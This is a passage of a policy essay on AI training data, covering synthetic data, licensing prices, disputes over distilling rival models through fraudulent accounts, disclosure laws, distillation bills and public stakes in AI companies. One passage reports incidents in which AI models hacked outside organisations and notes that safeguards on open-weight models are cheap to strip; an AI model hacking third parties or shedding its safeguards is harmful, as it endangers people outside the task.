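Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. MixtureVitae contains a lot of it, which may partly explain its good results. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic data out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can carry an open licence.

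*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, shows how hard it is to track where training text comes from. The model's developers let leading commercial models plan the work and write code, but allowed only models with downloadable weights to write the replies that Agaram learned from. An audit still found two places where text from the commercial models had got into the training data. The developers had also used a Tamil translation of the Alpaca dataset. The translation's licence permitted commercial use, although the English original's did not. Training on model-written replies meant the developers needed fewer Tamil writers, but they relied on models that other companies had trained on human writing.

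Reinforcement learning goes further, because nobody has to write the solutions. A developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as coding tasks with tests, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level from the rules alone. But an untrained language model would almost never write a working program, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Developers therefore normally start with a model already trained on human text. Programs also can't reliably judge the quality of some kinds of writing, such as eulogies.

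These methods have probably reduced developers' need for new human writing, especially in mathematics and programming. Most of the dependence on older writing remains, but it is now less direct. The reduced need for new writing weakens the bargaining position of someone writing a textbook today, but it does not show that past contributors did less. But contributors can't trace a model's debt back only as far as suits them. If the debt passes through synthetic text to the people who wrote the original, it arguably also passes through them to their teachers, and the contributors' claim starts to look like the public's claim to a common inheritance.

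### What buyers have paid

Developers have bought a good deal of training data, and the prices are some evidence of its value. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year. That May, OpenAI signed a five-year deal with News Corp that *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued at over $250 million. In July 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence for their books in November 2024, at $5,000 a title.

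At that price, a collection the size of Books3 would cost about $1 billion for three years, or $3.3 billion over a decade. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over the next decade. The books would cost less than 1% of the lower figure. This comparison doesn't show that $5,000 is the right price, because revenue is not profit and books are only a small part of the training data.

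Meta tried to license books but gave up because licensing was harder than it had expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta told the court that publishers often lacked the necessary rights, had too few titles to be useful or wanted unrealistic sums. It also argued that arranging hundreds of thousands of separate deals would cost far more than the books were worth as training data. Meta's account explains well why no market had formed, but it is weak evidence that the books were worth little, because a pirated library was available for free.

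Prices also depend on legal risk. Suppose an archive would raise a developer's profits by $10 million, and using it without permission carries a 10% chance of a $200 million judgment. If the developer is determined to use the archive, it should be willing to pay up to $20 million for a licence, the expected cost of being sued. If a court then rules that such training is fair use, the developer may pay nothing, although the archive improves the model as much as before. The $3,100 per book in Anthropic's settlement reflects legal risk even more directly.

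The price of training data also depends on bargaining power. The owner of a unique collection can ask for far more than one of fifty publishers with similar gardening books can. Developers also sometimes pay for convenience rather than copyright. Meta pointed out that companies pay for easy access to court opinions, which anyone may copy.

Pricing training data by the labour that went into it would give yet another figure. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data for their time, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. This is the cost of producing the writing, which may be much more or much less than the value it adds to a model.

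### Choosing a rule

Measurement is most useful once people have agreed on a rule for dividing a model's value. If they agree to use the Shapley value, and on who counts as a participant and what counts as value, experiments like the Norwegian one can indicate whether the contributors' share is closer to 5% or 50%. They can also show that newspapers deserve more than novels under that rule, but not that the rule is just.

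Someone might reasonably prefer to pay for effort, or to pay everyone the same, as some advocates of data dividends do. Under the Shapley value, a poet who spends ten years on a collection that changes no test score would get nothing. If the rule were applied strictly, the Norwegian novelists would owe money, because fiction lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues avoid this by raising negative shares to zero, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the measurements.

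## Whether developers may stop others from training on their models

Developers now train models partly on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, and the companies that sell those models often object. They rarely object to distillation in general. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they distil each other's too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted at a 2026 trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. The public complaints are mostly about Chinese companies.

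### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests and cost far less to use. Within days, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The think tank FDD described the memo as an allegation of theft in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Free-riding is a different charge from theft, since a café that opens beside a busy theatre free-rides on the theatre's audience without stealing anything.

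Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In written testimony to the House committee in April, the policy researcher Mahmood said that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. Musk, xAI's founder, admits to the same practice, although he did not say that xAI had used false accounts.

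The US government took the developers' side. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an April White House memo that blamed foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, for distillation campaigns. In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as "the core" of these companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the China committee jointly concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities taken from American models.

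DeepSeek's researchers had already denied part of this in September 2025, when they published a paper on R1 in *Nature*. They told its reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had probably learned from some AI-written text on the open web. The American agencies contradict them, listing R1 among the models they say DeepSeek trained through organised distillation. China's government also rejects the American accusations. An outsider would need DeepSeek's training data to settle the matter, and DeepSeek keeps that secret, as its American rivals do theirs.

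### Copyright, contract, secrecy and fraud

Copyright would be a developer's strongest legal tool against distillation, because it binds people who never agreed to the developer's terms. But US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The court did not decide whether someone who writes a prompt is the author of the output. The Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the model produces the rhymes and wording, so the Office would not protect the poem.

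If anyone owns copyright in such a text, it is more likely to be the customer than the developer. A rival that wrote the prompts could therefore have a better claim to Claude's answers than Anthropic has. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reach the same conclusion about outputs and think that weights are probably unprotected too. They consider whether a developer could get round this by making a model memorise works the developer owns and then claiming that the weights contain them. They doubt that any developer would try it, because copyright owners are making the same argument against developers.

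Contract law fits developers' claims better, because most large developers forbid customers to train competing models on outputs. When Henderson and Lemley wrote about these terms, developers had suspended accounts for violations but had never sued for damages or an injunction. The terms also bind only customers, not strangers who find the outputs online.

A court might not enforce the ban even against a customer. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that copyright law does not normally override a simple contract between two parties, and many courts have followed it. But Henderson and Lemley find that other courts have recently become more sceptical of contracts that create something like copyright where none exists. In 2024 Judge William Alsup rejected an attempt by the social network X to stop a company from copying its users' public posts, reasoning that X was trying to set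 up its own private copyright system.

Competition law could also limit developers' ability to stop others from training on their models. A company is usually free to refuse a customer, but courts are more suspicious when it requires customers to promise not to compete. In one older case, a court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its licence barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years.

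Trade secret law protects a model's weights while they stay hidden, but a developer can hardly claim that answers are secret when anyone with an account can get them. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. Sokhansanj accepts that a trade secret claim would be stronger if a rival had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. The September advisory, however, alleges that Chinese companies extracted reasoning, so a court might now take the claim more seriously.

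Developers' remaining option is to claim fraud. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who get into a computer system without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly, so someone who is allowed into a system does not usually break this law by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. But a company banned by Anthropic that returns under a false name may well break it. Sokhansanj considers this the most promising route for developers.

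| Claim | Does it cover the use of outputs? | Does it reach someone who never accepted the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Usually not, without a human author | Yes, where copyright exists |
| Contract | Yes, though a court may not enforce it | No |
| Trade secret | Rarely, because customers see the outputs | Only if they knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the secret improperly |
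| Computer fraud | No, it covers how someone got access | Yes, if they got access by deception |

A start-up that finds Claude's answers on an open website and trains on them is probably within its rights in the United States. Sokhansanj concludes that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because a rival that distills a model doesn't take its weights or code.

### The charge of inconsistency

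On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told a New York court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later the security agencies published their advisory against distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, complains that Washington "can’t have it both ways". One can set out the charge as a short argument:

1. A developer may train on published text without a licence, because its model only learns from the text.
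2. A rival that trains on a model's outputs also only learns from text.
3. So a rival may train on a model's outputs without a licence.

A rival that trains on a developer's outputs looks to have a slightly better case than a developer that trains on novels, since novels have copyright and outputs generally don't. For this reason, Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or just learning.

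The argument doesn't show which practice should change. Someone who is sure that distillation is wrong can use it to conclude that developers shouldn't have trained on novels without permission. The argument is also weaker against the Justice Department and the security agencies, which arguably have a consistent goal of keeping American developers ahead of Chinese ones. It has more force against a developer that appeals to a general freedom to learn, because the developer's rivals would have that freedom too.

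A developer can escape the charge only by finding a relevant difference between the two kinds of training. The plausible differences are that the customer agreed not to train on the model, that the rival lied to get access, that the rival built a direct competitor, and that the result is dangerous.

### Promises and false names

Breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody owns the thing you promised not to use. Suppose a cook teaches you her grandmother's stew after you promise not to open a restaurant with it. The recipe may have no legal protection, but you'd still wrong her by opening the restaurant. Developers can make the same argument against customers who train on their models after accepting terms that forbid it. A novelist can't use this argument against developers who train on her books, because they never promised her anything.

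But many websites have terms too. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for taking its users' posts in breach of its user agreement, so Anthropic faces an accusation much like the one it makes against others. Meta, which trained its Llama models on pirated books, has refused to let Apple scrape Facebook for training, as Henderson and Lemley note. Publishers and forums that had posted terms could therefore use this argument against developers, although courts are reluctant to enforce terms against visitors to pages that anyone can read without logging in. Most individual authors can't use it, in large part because of timing. OpenAI knew about distillation when it drafted its terms, while a novelist in 2009 had no reason to write "not for training AI" on her title page.

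Critics of online consent argue that clicking "I agree" doesn't really commit a forum user who never read the terms, which raises the question of why it should commit a rival developer. I think it should, because a company that has lawyers and could afford to build its model another way is much better placed to understand and refuse the terms than someone asking about a leaking tap on a forum.

Deception gives a developer stronger grounds for complaint than a broken promise does. Lying to get into a system is wrong whatever one then does there, and the freedom to learn doesn't include using a false name. If Anthropic's account is right, the three Chinese companies wronged it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so these companies could not have bought access honestly, but a seller is normally entitled to refuse. Authors who would have refused to license their books could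 claim the same right.

Authors can make almost the same argument, because downloading novels from a pirate library, though not exactly lying, is also a wrongful way to get text. Alsup treated Anthropic's piracy as separate from its training, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept its models. If a court treated distillation the same way, MiniMax might owe Anthropic damages for the false accounts but could keep the model it had trained. A developer that wants a distilled model destroyed will need to explain why its own models should be kept.

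### Competition and danger

Developers also complain that copying a model costs much less than building one. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, estimates that a foreign rival can follow six to twelve months behind the leaders for 5 to 10% of what they spend, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and a rival distils something nearly as good for $75 million. If each has 10 million customers, the developer must earn $100 per customer to recover its costs, while the rival needs only $7.50. If that happened every time, investors would have no good reason to fund the next model.

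This is a serious point about incentives, but writers and publishers make it too. A publisher pays for a reporter to spend three months on a story, and a chatbot can summarise it in seconds. Thomson Reuters beat Ross largely because Ross had used its work to compete with it. OpenAI could use that ruling against DeepSeek if outputs had copyright, but publishers can already try to use it against OpenAI. Developers still have a better complaint about competition than most novelists do, because one chatbot is a very close substitute for another, while few people who want to read a particular novel will accept a conversation with ChatGPT instead. But their complaint is perhaps not much better than that of news websites or stock photographers.

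The incentive argument also justifies a weaker restriction than developers ask for. Their current terms ban distillation with no time limit, but a ban covering only a model's first year might preserve most of the incentive, since a head start of six to twelve months is worth something. Patents expire too, even though the competition that follows hurts the inventor.

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons, and that foreign governments could use such models for military purposes. Authors have no real equivalent of this argument, because a developer's failure to pay them doesn't make anyone more able to build a weapon. If distillation does spread dangerous abilities, a government could restrict it and still allow training on books without contradicting itself.

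It is uncertain how much distillation spreads dangerous abilities. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic counted, or about 1%, yet its models are among China's best. This is decent evidence that a strong developer doesn't need Claude in particular, but weaker evidence about distillation as a whole. Anthropic could count only the use of its own models, and the September advisory accuses DeepSeek of targeting several American companies. Sokhansanj wants a government laboratory to test whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities, and whether people could get the same help from models already free to download.

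The House Committee on Homeland Security gives a more alarming example, the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download the weights of Zhipu's model, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. But the model would be just as dangerous if Zhipu had never distilled anything, because the danger comes from what it can do and from the release of its weights. A rule against distillation would therefore not cover an equally dangerous model trained from scratch.

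Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants to restrict distillation to give American developers more time to make their models safe. Hansen begins with incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside organisations. These incidents are good reasons to want more time, but they give little reason to assume that the developers who already have the most capable models should be trusted to use that time well.

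The danger of distillation also doesn't give the developer a right of its own to forbid it. If a developer could ban distillation because it was dangerous, it could presumably also permit it for a fee, and the payment wouldn't make the model any safer. The public has an interest in that decision, and a company's terms of service are a strange place to make it. Henderson and Lemley similarly want legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

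### Secret datasets

Developers close off their datasets as well as their outputs. California's AB 2013, the disclosure law that xAI is challenging in a federal appeals court, also requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar disclosure rule for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model they put on the European market. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the rule since August 2026. Under the Commission's template, developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by how much text each supplied. A newspaper can therefore find out whether it was a major source, but the summary usually won't show a novelist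 whether a developer used her book.

The template also asks developers to identify commercial models that produced their synthetic data. Disclosure could therefore help OpenAI learn whether DeepSeek trained on ChatGPT's answers, as well as help authors learn whether a developer trained on their books. A developer that calls its own dataset a trade secret makes it easier for rivals to do the same, and then nobody can check whose work a model was trained on. xAI is in the weakest position, since it has accused others of distilling its models, has distilled OpenAI's, and is asking a court to let it keep its data sources secret.

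Secrecy has one defence that is consistent with the freedom to learn. Novelists may learn from Agatha Christie without having to publish a list of everything they have read. Likewise, a developer can consistently say that anyone may learn from what they can see and that nobody has to show everything. But it can't easily add that its rivals mustn't learn from the outputs it has chosen to sell.

### The bills in Congress

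The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, would come closest to giving American developers what they want. It would have the government identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks", publish a list of them and authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April 2026 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that the work would cost $35 million by 2031. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen was urging it to do so.

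As introduced, the bill counts querying an American closed model to train another one as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. A foreign company that opened an account under its real name and paid its bills could therefore be an attacker if the developer's terms forbade such training. The definition of a suspect entity includes any foreign person who attempts such an attack, not just those in China and Russia, so it could cover a start-up in Paris. The bill defines a model's owner as an American with intellectual property rights or contractual rights sufficient to restrict access. It would give contract terms much of the force they lack in the courts, without anyone having to decide whether outputs are property.

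The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but calls this definition too broad, partly because it relies heavily on terms of service. Developers write those terms and can change them. A narrower bill could keep the provisions on false credentials and access controls but drop the one on terms of service. It would punish the conduct that developers have the best case for punishing, without making a private company's rule against competitors part of American foreign policy.

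The newer AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. Starting with a definition is sensible, and H.R. 8283 would have benefited from the same step.

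The government could also act without a new law by adding the accused companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Zhipu is already on it. But the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### How many companies could build advanced AI

Contributors would not be paid under any of these rules. Even if MiniMax paid Anthropic for every exchange, the people whose writing Claude was trained on would receive nothing. The rules would mainly affect who can build a capable model and who needs permission to do so.

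Distillation lets more companies build models. If ten companies can raise $1 billion for a model and a hundred can raise $100 million, Harrigan's figures imply that a fully enforced ban could reduce the number of companies building them from a hundred to ten. Sokhansanj warns that letting the leading developers learn from everyone, while giving them broad rights to stop others learning from them, would concentrate capabilities and economic power. Even the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of building open models. A ban could also affect American businesses considerably, because many use cheap Chinese models, and the House Committee on Homeland Security found no American open-weight alternative that could match those models on price and performance.

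But the ninety extra companies would be followers, because they can distil only models that the leaders have already built and chosen to sell. If a leader keeps its best model for internal use, the followers cannot copy it. Allowing distillation therefore greatly increases competition in chatbots but does less to weaken the leaders' control over the most advanced systems. It may also make those systems harder to govern, since inspectors can visit ten companies more easily than a hundred, and no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

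Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably prefer fewer developers for that reason, but they should still want a public authority to decide who they are. Under the current terms of service, the incumbents decide, and they have a commercial reason to exclude careful competitors as well as reckless ones.

The rules on training data and the rules on outputs also interact. Suppose courts require developers to license books and articles from now on, but let them keep the models they have already trained, as Anthropic's settlement did. Suppose Congress also makes bans on distillation enforceable against everyone. A company founded in 2027 would then have to pay for human writing that its older rivals got for nothing, and could not train on the outputs of those rivals' models. It could still use openly licensed text. Authors might win some money, and the companies they had sued would face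 fewer competitors.

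## Whether a share of the profits gives the public control

Rules about training data and outputs affect who can build advanced AI, but they don't give the public a stake in the companies that build it. Several politicians and developers have proposed plans that would. Some would give the public only money, while others would also give it votes. An academic proposal would instead give a public body control over training data.

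### Half the stock and half the votes

Bernie Sanders made the largest proposal in June 2026, arguing that AI comes from shared knowledge. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax AI companies once, in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a sovereign wealth fund, so someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It would therefore cover chipmakers as well as chatbot companies. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so the fund's half would be only about 6% of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects it to hold.

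Founders often hold special shares with extra votes, so half of a company's shares may carry much less than half of its votes. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold 20 special shares with ten votes each. If the fund received 100 new ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 26% of the votes, and the founders would still have a majority. The bill avoids this by giving the fund half of every class of share. In this example, the fund would get 80 ordinary shares and 20 special ones, which together carry half the votes.

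A seven-member commission would cast these votes and choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. The representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes Sanders as saying that the government could use its votes and "an equal representation on each company's board" to block harmful decisions.

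With half the votes, the commission could block a merger or anything else that needs a majority of the shareholder vote. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because it would need only one other shareholder to agree or fail to vote. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model, and a board may leave that decision to executives. If the board splits evenly on a motion to stop a release, the motion fails and the release goes ahead. The commission would therefore have a lot of influence over who runs a company, but it could not reliably block a release unless the company's rules required board approval first.

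The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This protects competition but might also stop the commission from making every developer delay a dangerous kind of model at the same time. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". An ordinary law setting the same limits for every developer would do that better, and Congress could pass one without owning any shares.

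Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to split its AI business from its rocket business.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would be about $43 each.

The payments are less certain than Sanders's estimate suggests. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so Congress would still have to vote to spend it. The bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses for the same $350 billion, and $1,000 cheques would take nearly all of it.

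For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would also have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get the other half. Many AI developers are far from being able to pay this much. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, and that Anthropic was on course in June for its first profitable quarter.

The fund could sell shares instead. The bill follows a proposal in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who write that such a fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That may be true of occasional small sales, but not of sales large enough to pay for the cheques. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares every year, its stake, and the public's share of the votes with it, would drop below half in the first year and to about 30% after ten.

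Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if share prices halved, the payments would too, and a family of four that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would lose $2,000 of it.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary gifts

OpenAI proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. AI companies would donate shares to the fund, which might pass the returns directly to citizens. According to Fortune, the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks about a deal. Sam Altman's idea was for each leading AI company to give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

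At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, everyone would get about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the annual payment would be about $100.

Donald Trump has mainly talked about the money. He said a government stake in AI companies would benefit Americans because "it would make 'em rich", a phrase Hale (2026) used as a title. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that he had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although Anthropic was staying out of the plan for donated shares.

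The Trump administration has already taken stakes in many companies. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including Intel and U.S. Steel. At Intel, the government gets the financial benefit of owning about 10% of the shares but has almost no control, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it took a single "golden share" that pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad.

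Anthropic apparently wants its proposed national funds to have some influence, since the U.S. Senate bill quotes the company as saying that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread wealth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, according to Fortune (2026). On Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $47 billion in May, that would raise $1.4 billion a year, or about $4 per American. A revenue tax gives the public no votes, but it raises money even when companies are making losses, and it doesn't require valuing their shares.

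In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed an earlier voluntary plan, the windfall clause, under which companies promise part of any enormous future profits. If a clause took 20% of annual profit above 1% of world output, the threshold would now be about $1.2 trillion, since world output is roughly $120 trillion. A company earning $100 billion would owe nothing, while one earning $2 trillion would owe 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, which is $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world. Signing costs a company almost nothing today, but somebody would have to enforce the promise later. The clause would also leave all the company's decisions to its owners.

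Critics suspect that developers offer small stakes to buy goodwill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect voluntary deals to give the public non-voting shares or a cut of the revenue, and say that companies making such deals would in effect be bribing Trump to hold off regulation. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Altman offered a voluntary 5% when he met Sanders, who dismissed it as buying off the public, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

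Such a gift could pay for itself. Shareholders who give up 5% of a company break even if the gift lowers the chance of a 50% tax by ten percentage points. Sanders's bill probably never had a 10% chance of passing, so fear of that bill alone wouldn't justify the gift. But the gift could also make the government friendlier, which could mean lighter regulation and more public contracts. The public would still be richer if OpenAI handed over $42.5 billion in shares and the government gave up nothing in return. It would be much easier to judge whether that is the deal if the government had to publish its terms.

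### Controlling the data instead

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes giving the public control over data that AI companies need, without changing who owns the companies. A national public data trust, run by trustees who represent a wide range of society, would collect text and images from the internet, along with the ratings that developers pay people to give their models' answers. The trust would license this data to commercial developers.

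In return, the trust could ask for a percentage of revenue, much as Canada puts a levy on blank CDs and passes the money to musicians. It could also set conditions on how developers release their models, such as requiring regular outside audits or allowing access only over the internet, with limits on each customer's use. Royalties could begin at once, whereas Chan and colleagues point out that a windfall tax has to wait for AI with enormous economic effects.

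The plan works only if developers can't get the data elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest inspections to check that developers train only on the trust's data. But the trust would have little leverage over developers that already have copies of most of the public web. If courts decide that training is fair use, developers won't need a licence either, so Congress would have to forbid them to collect data themselves. If Congress were willing to do that, it could require the audits directly. The trust would be more useful for data that developers don't yet have, such as public health records, if patients agreed to let it manage them.

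| Proposal | Money | Power over developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | About $1,000 a year per American, if Congress votes for it | Half the votes, plus board seats | In a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | About $6 a year per American, or $100 if every company in Sanders's bill did the same | Probably none | No known deal |
| Anthropic's national funds | Not specified | Some influence | Suggestion |
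| Amodei's 3% revenue tax | About $4 a year per American from Anthropic | None | Suggestion |
| Windfall clause | Nothing until profits are enormous | None | No leading developer appears to have signed one |
| Public data trust | A royalty, to be negotiated | Conditions on developers that need its data | Academic proposal |

Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it (FastDemocracy, *S 4825*, 2026). According to Roll Call (2026), it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

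Some Americans may profit from AI companies without any of these plans. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expects some of the biggest public pension plans to gain long before the government sets up a fund. A retired teacher could then benefit from Anthropic's growth without any say in what it builds.

### What Norway and Alaska control

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a dividend since 1982. Schena puts the state's Permanent Fund at $91 billion. This is about $123,000 per resident, or six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Yet the 2026 dividend is only $1,200. The state uses much of the fund's income to pay for public services.

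The dividend also varies widely, and was $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents could receive only what the legislature chose to appropriate. Under Sanders's bill, Americans would be in the same position.

Alaska's oil dividend does not give its recipients a say in oil production. Children receive it but have no say in where companies drill. The state government decides which of its land to lease to oil companies, and adult citizens influence those decisions by voting, as they could without the dividend.

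Norway's government spends a small part of the country's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, through the ordinary budget each year rather than sending citizens cheques. The fund invests only abroad and normally can't hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. Norway instead controls its oil through drilling licences, safety rules and a majority stake in the oil company Equinor, which the state holds separately from the fund.

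In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports another difference, raised by Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute. Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven is criticizing Sanders for taking something the government doesn't own, but the difference also matters for control, because both governments had power over the oil before they received money from it. Sanders hopes to get power over AI from the shares themselves, and neither fund is evidence that this works.

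### Confiscation

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", calls the Sanders plan "straight up confiscation of property", The Next Web reports. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, also objects that the bill would override company bylaws and the shareholder votes normally needed to issue new shares.

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. If a court decided that the share transfer was a taking, the government might owe about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts very rarely treat taxes as takings. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case is useful evidence that a tax need not be in cash, but a packer who gave up some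 shells still ran the business, while the owners of an AI company would lose half their votes.

A second constitutional rule, which may be harder to get around, requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Taxes on owning property generally count as direct. Sanders's bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, which would be exempt, but a court might decide that it is a tax on ownership. The outcome is very uncertain because Congress has never passed a tax like this.

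A supporter could argue that developers took their training data unjustly, so their shareholders have no rightful claim to defend. That argument may not apply to companies that only make chips or run data centres, which the tax would also cover, because they may never have trained a model on anyone's work.

### Lost investment

The bill could do most harm to future investment. Whenever a company issued new shares after the first tax, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. If it sold $10 billion of shares to pay for a data centre, private shareholders would bear the whole cost, but the fund would get half of whatever the data centre added to the company's value. Existing private shareholders would gain only if the data centre was worth more than $20 billion.

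This rule would stop some worthwhile projects. Investors would normally fund the earlier example, a model that costs $10 billion and has a one in five chance of success, if success were worth $80 billion. Under the bill, their half would be worth only $8 billion on average, less than the model costs. If success were worth $300 billion, their half would average $30 billion and they would still fund it. The company could avoid the problem by borrowing the $10 billion, since the fund would then share the cost through the repayments. But lenders are often wary of companies that lose billions of dollars a year.

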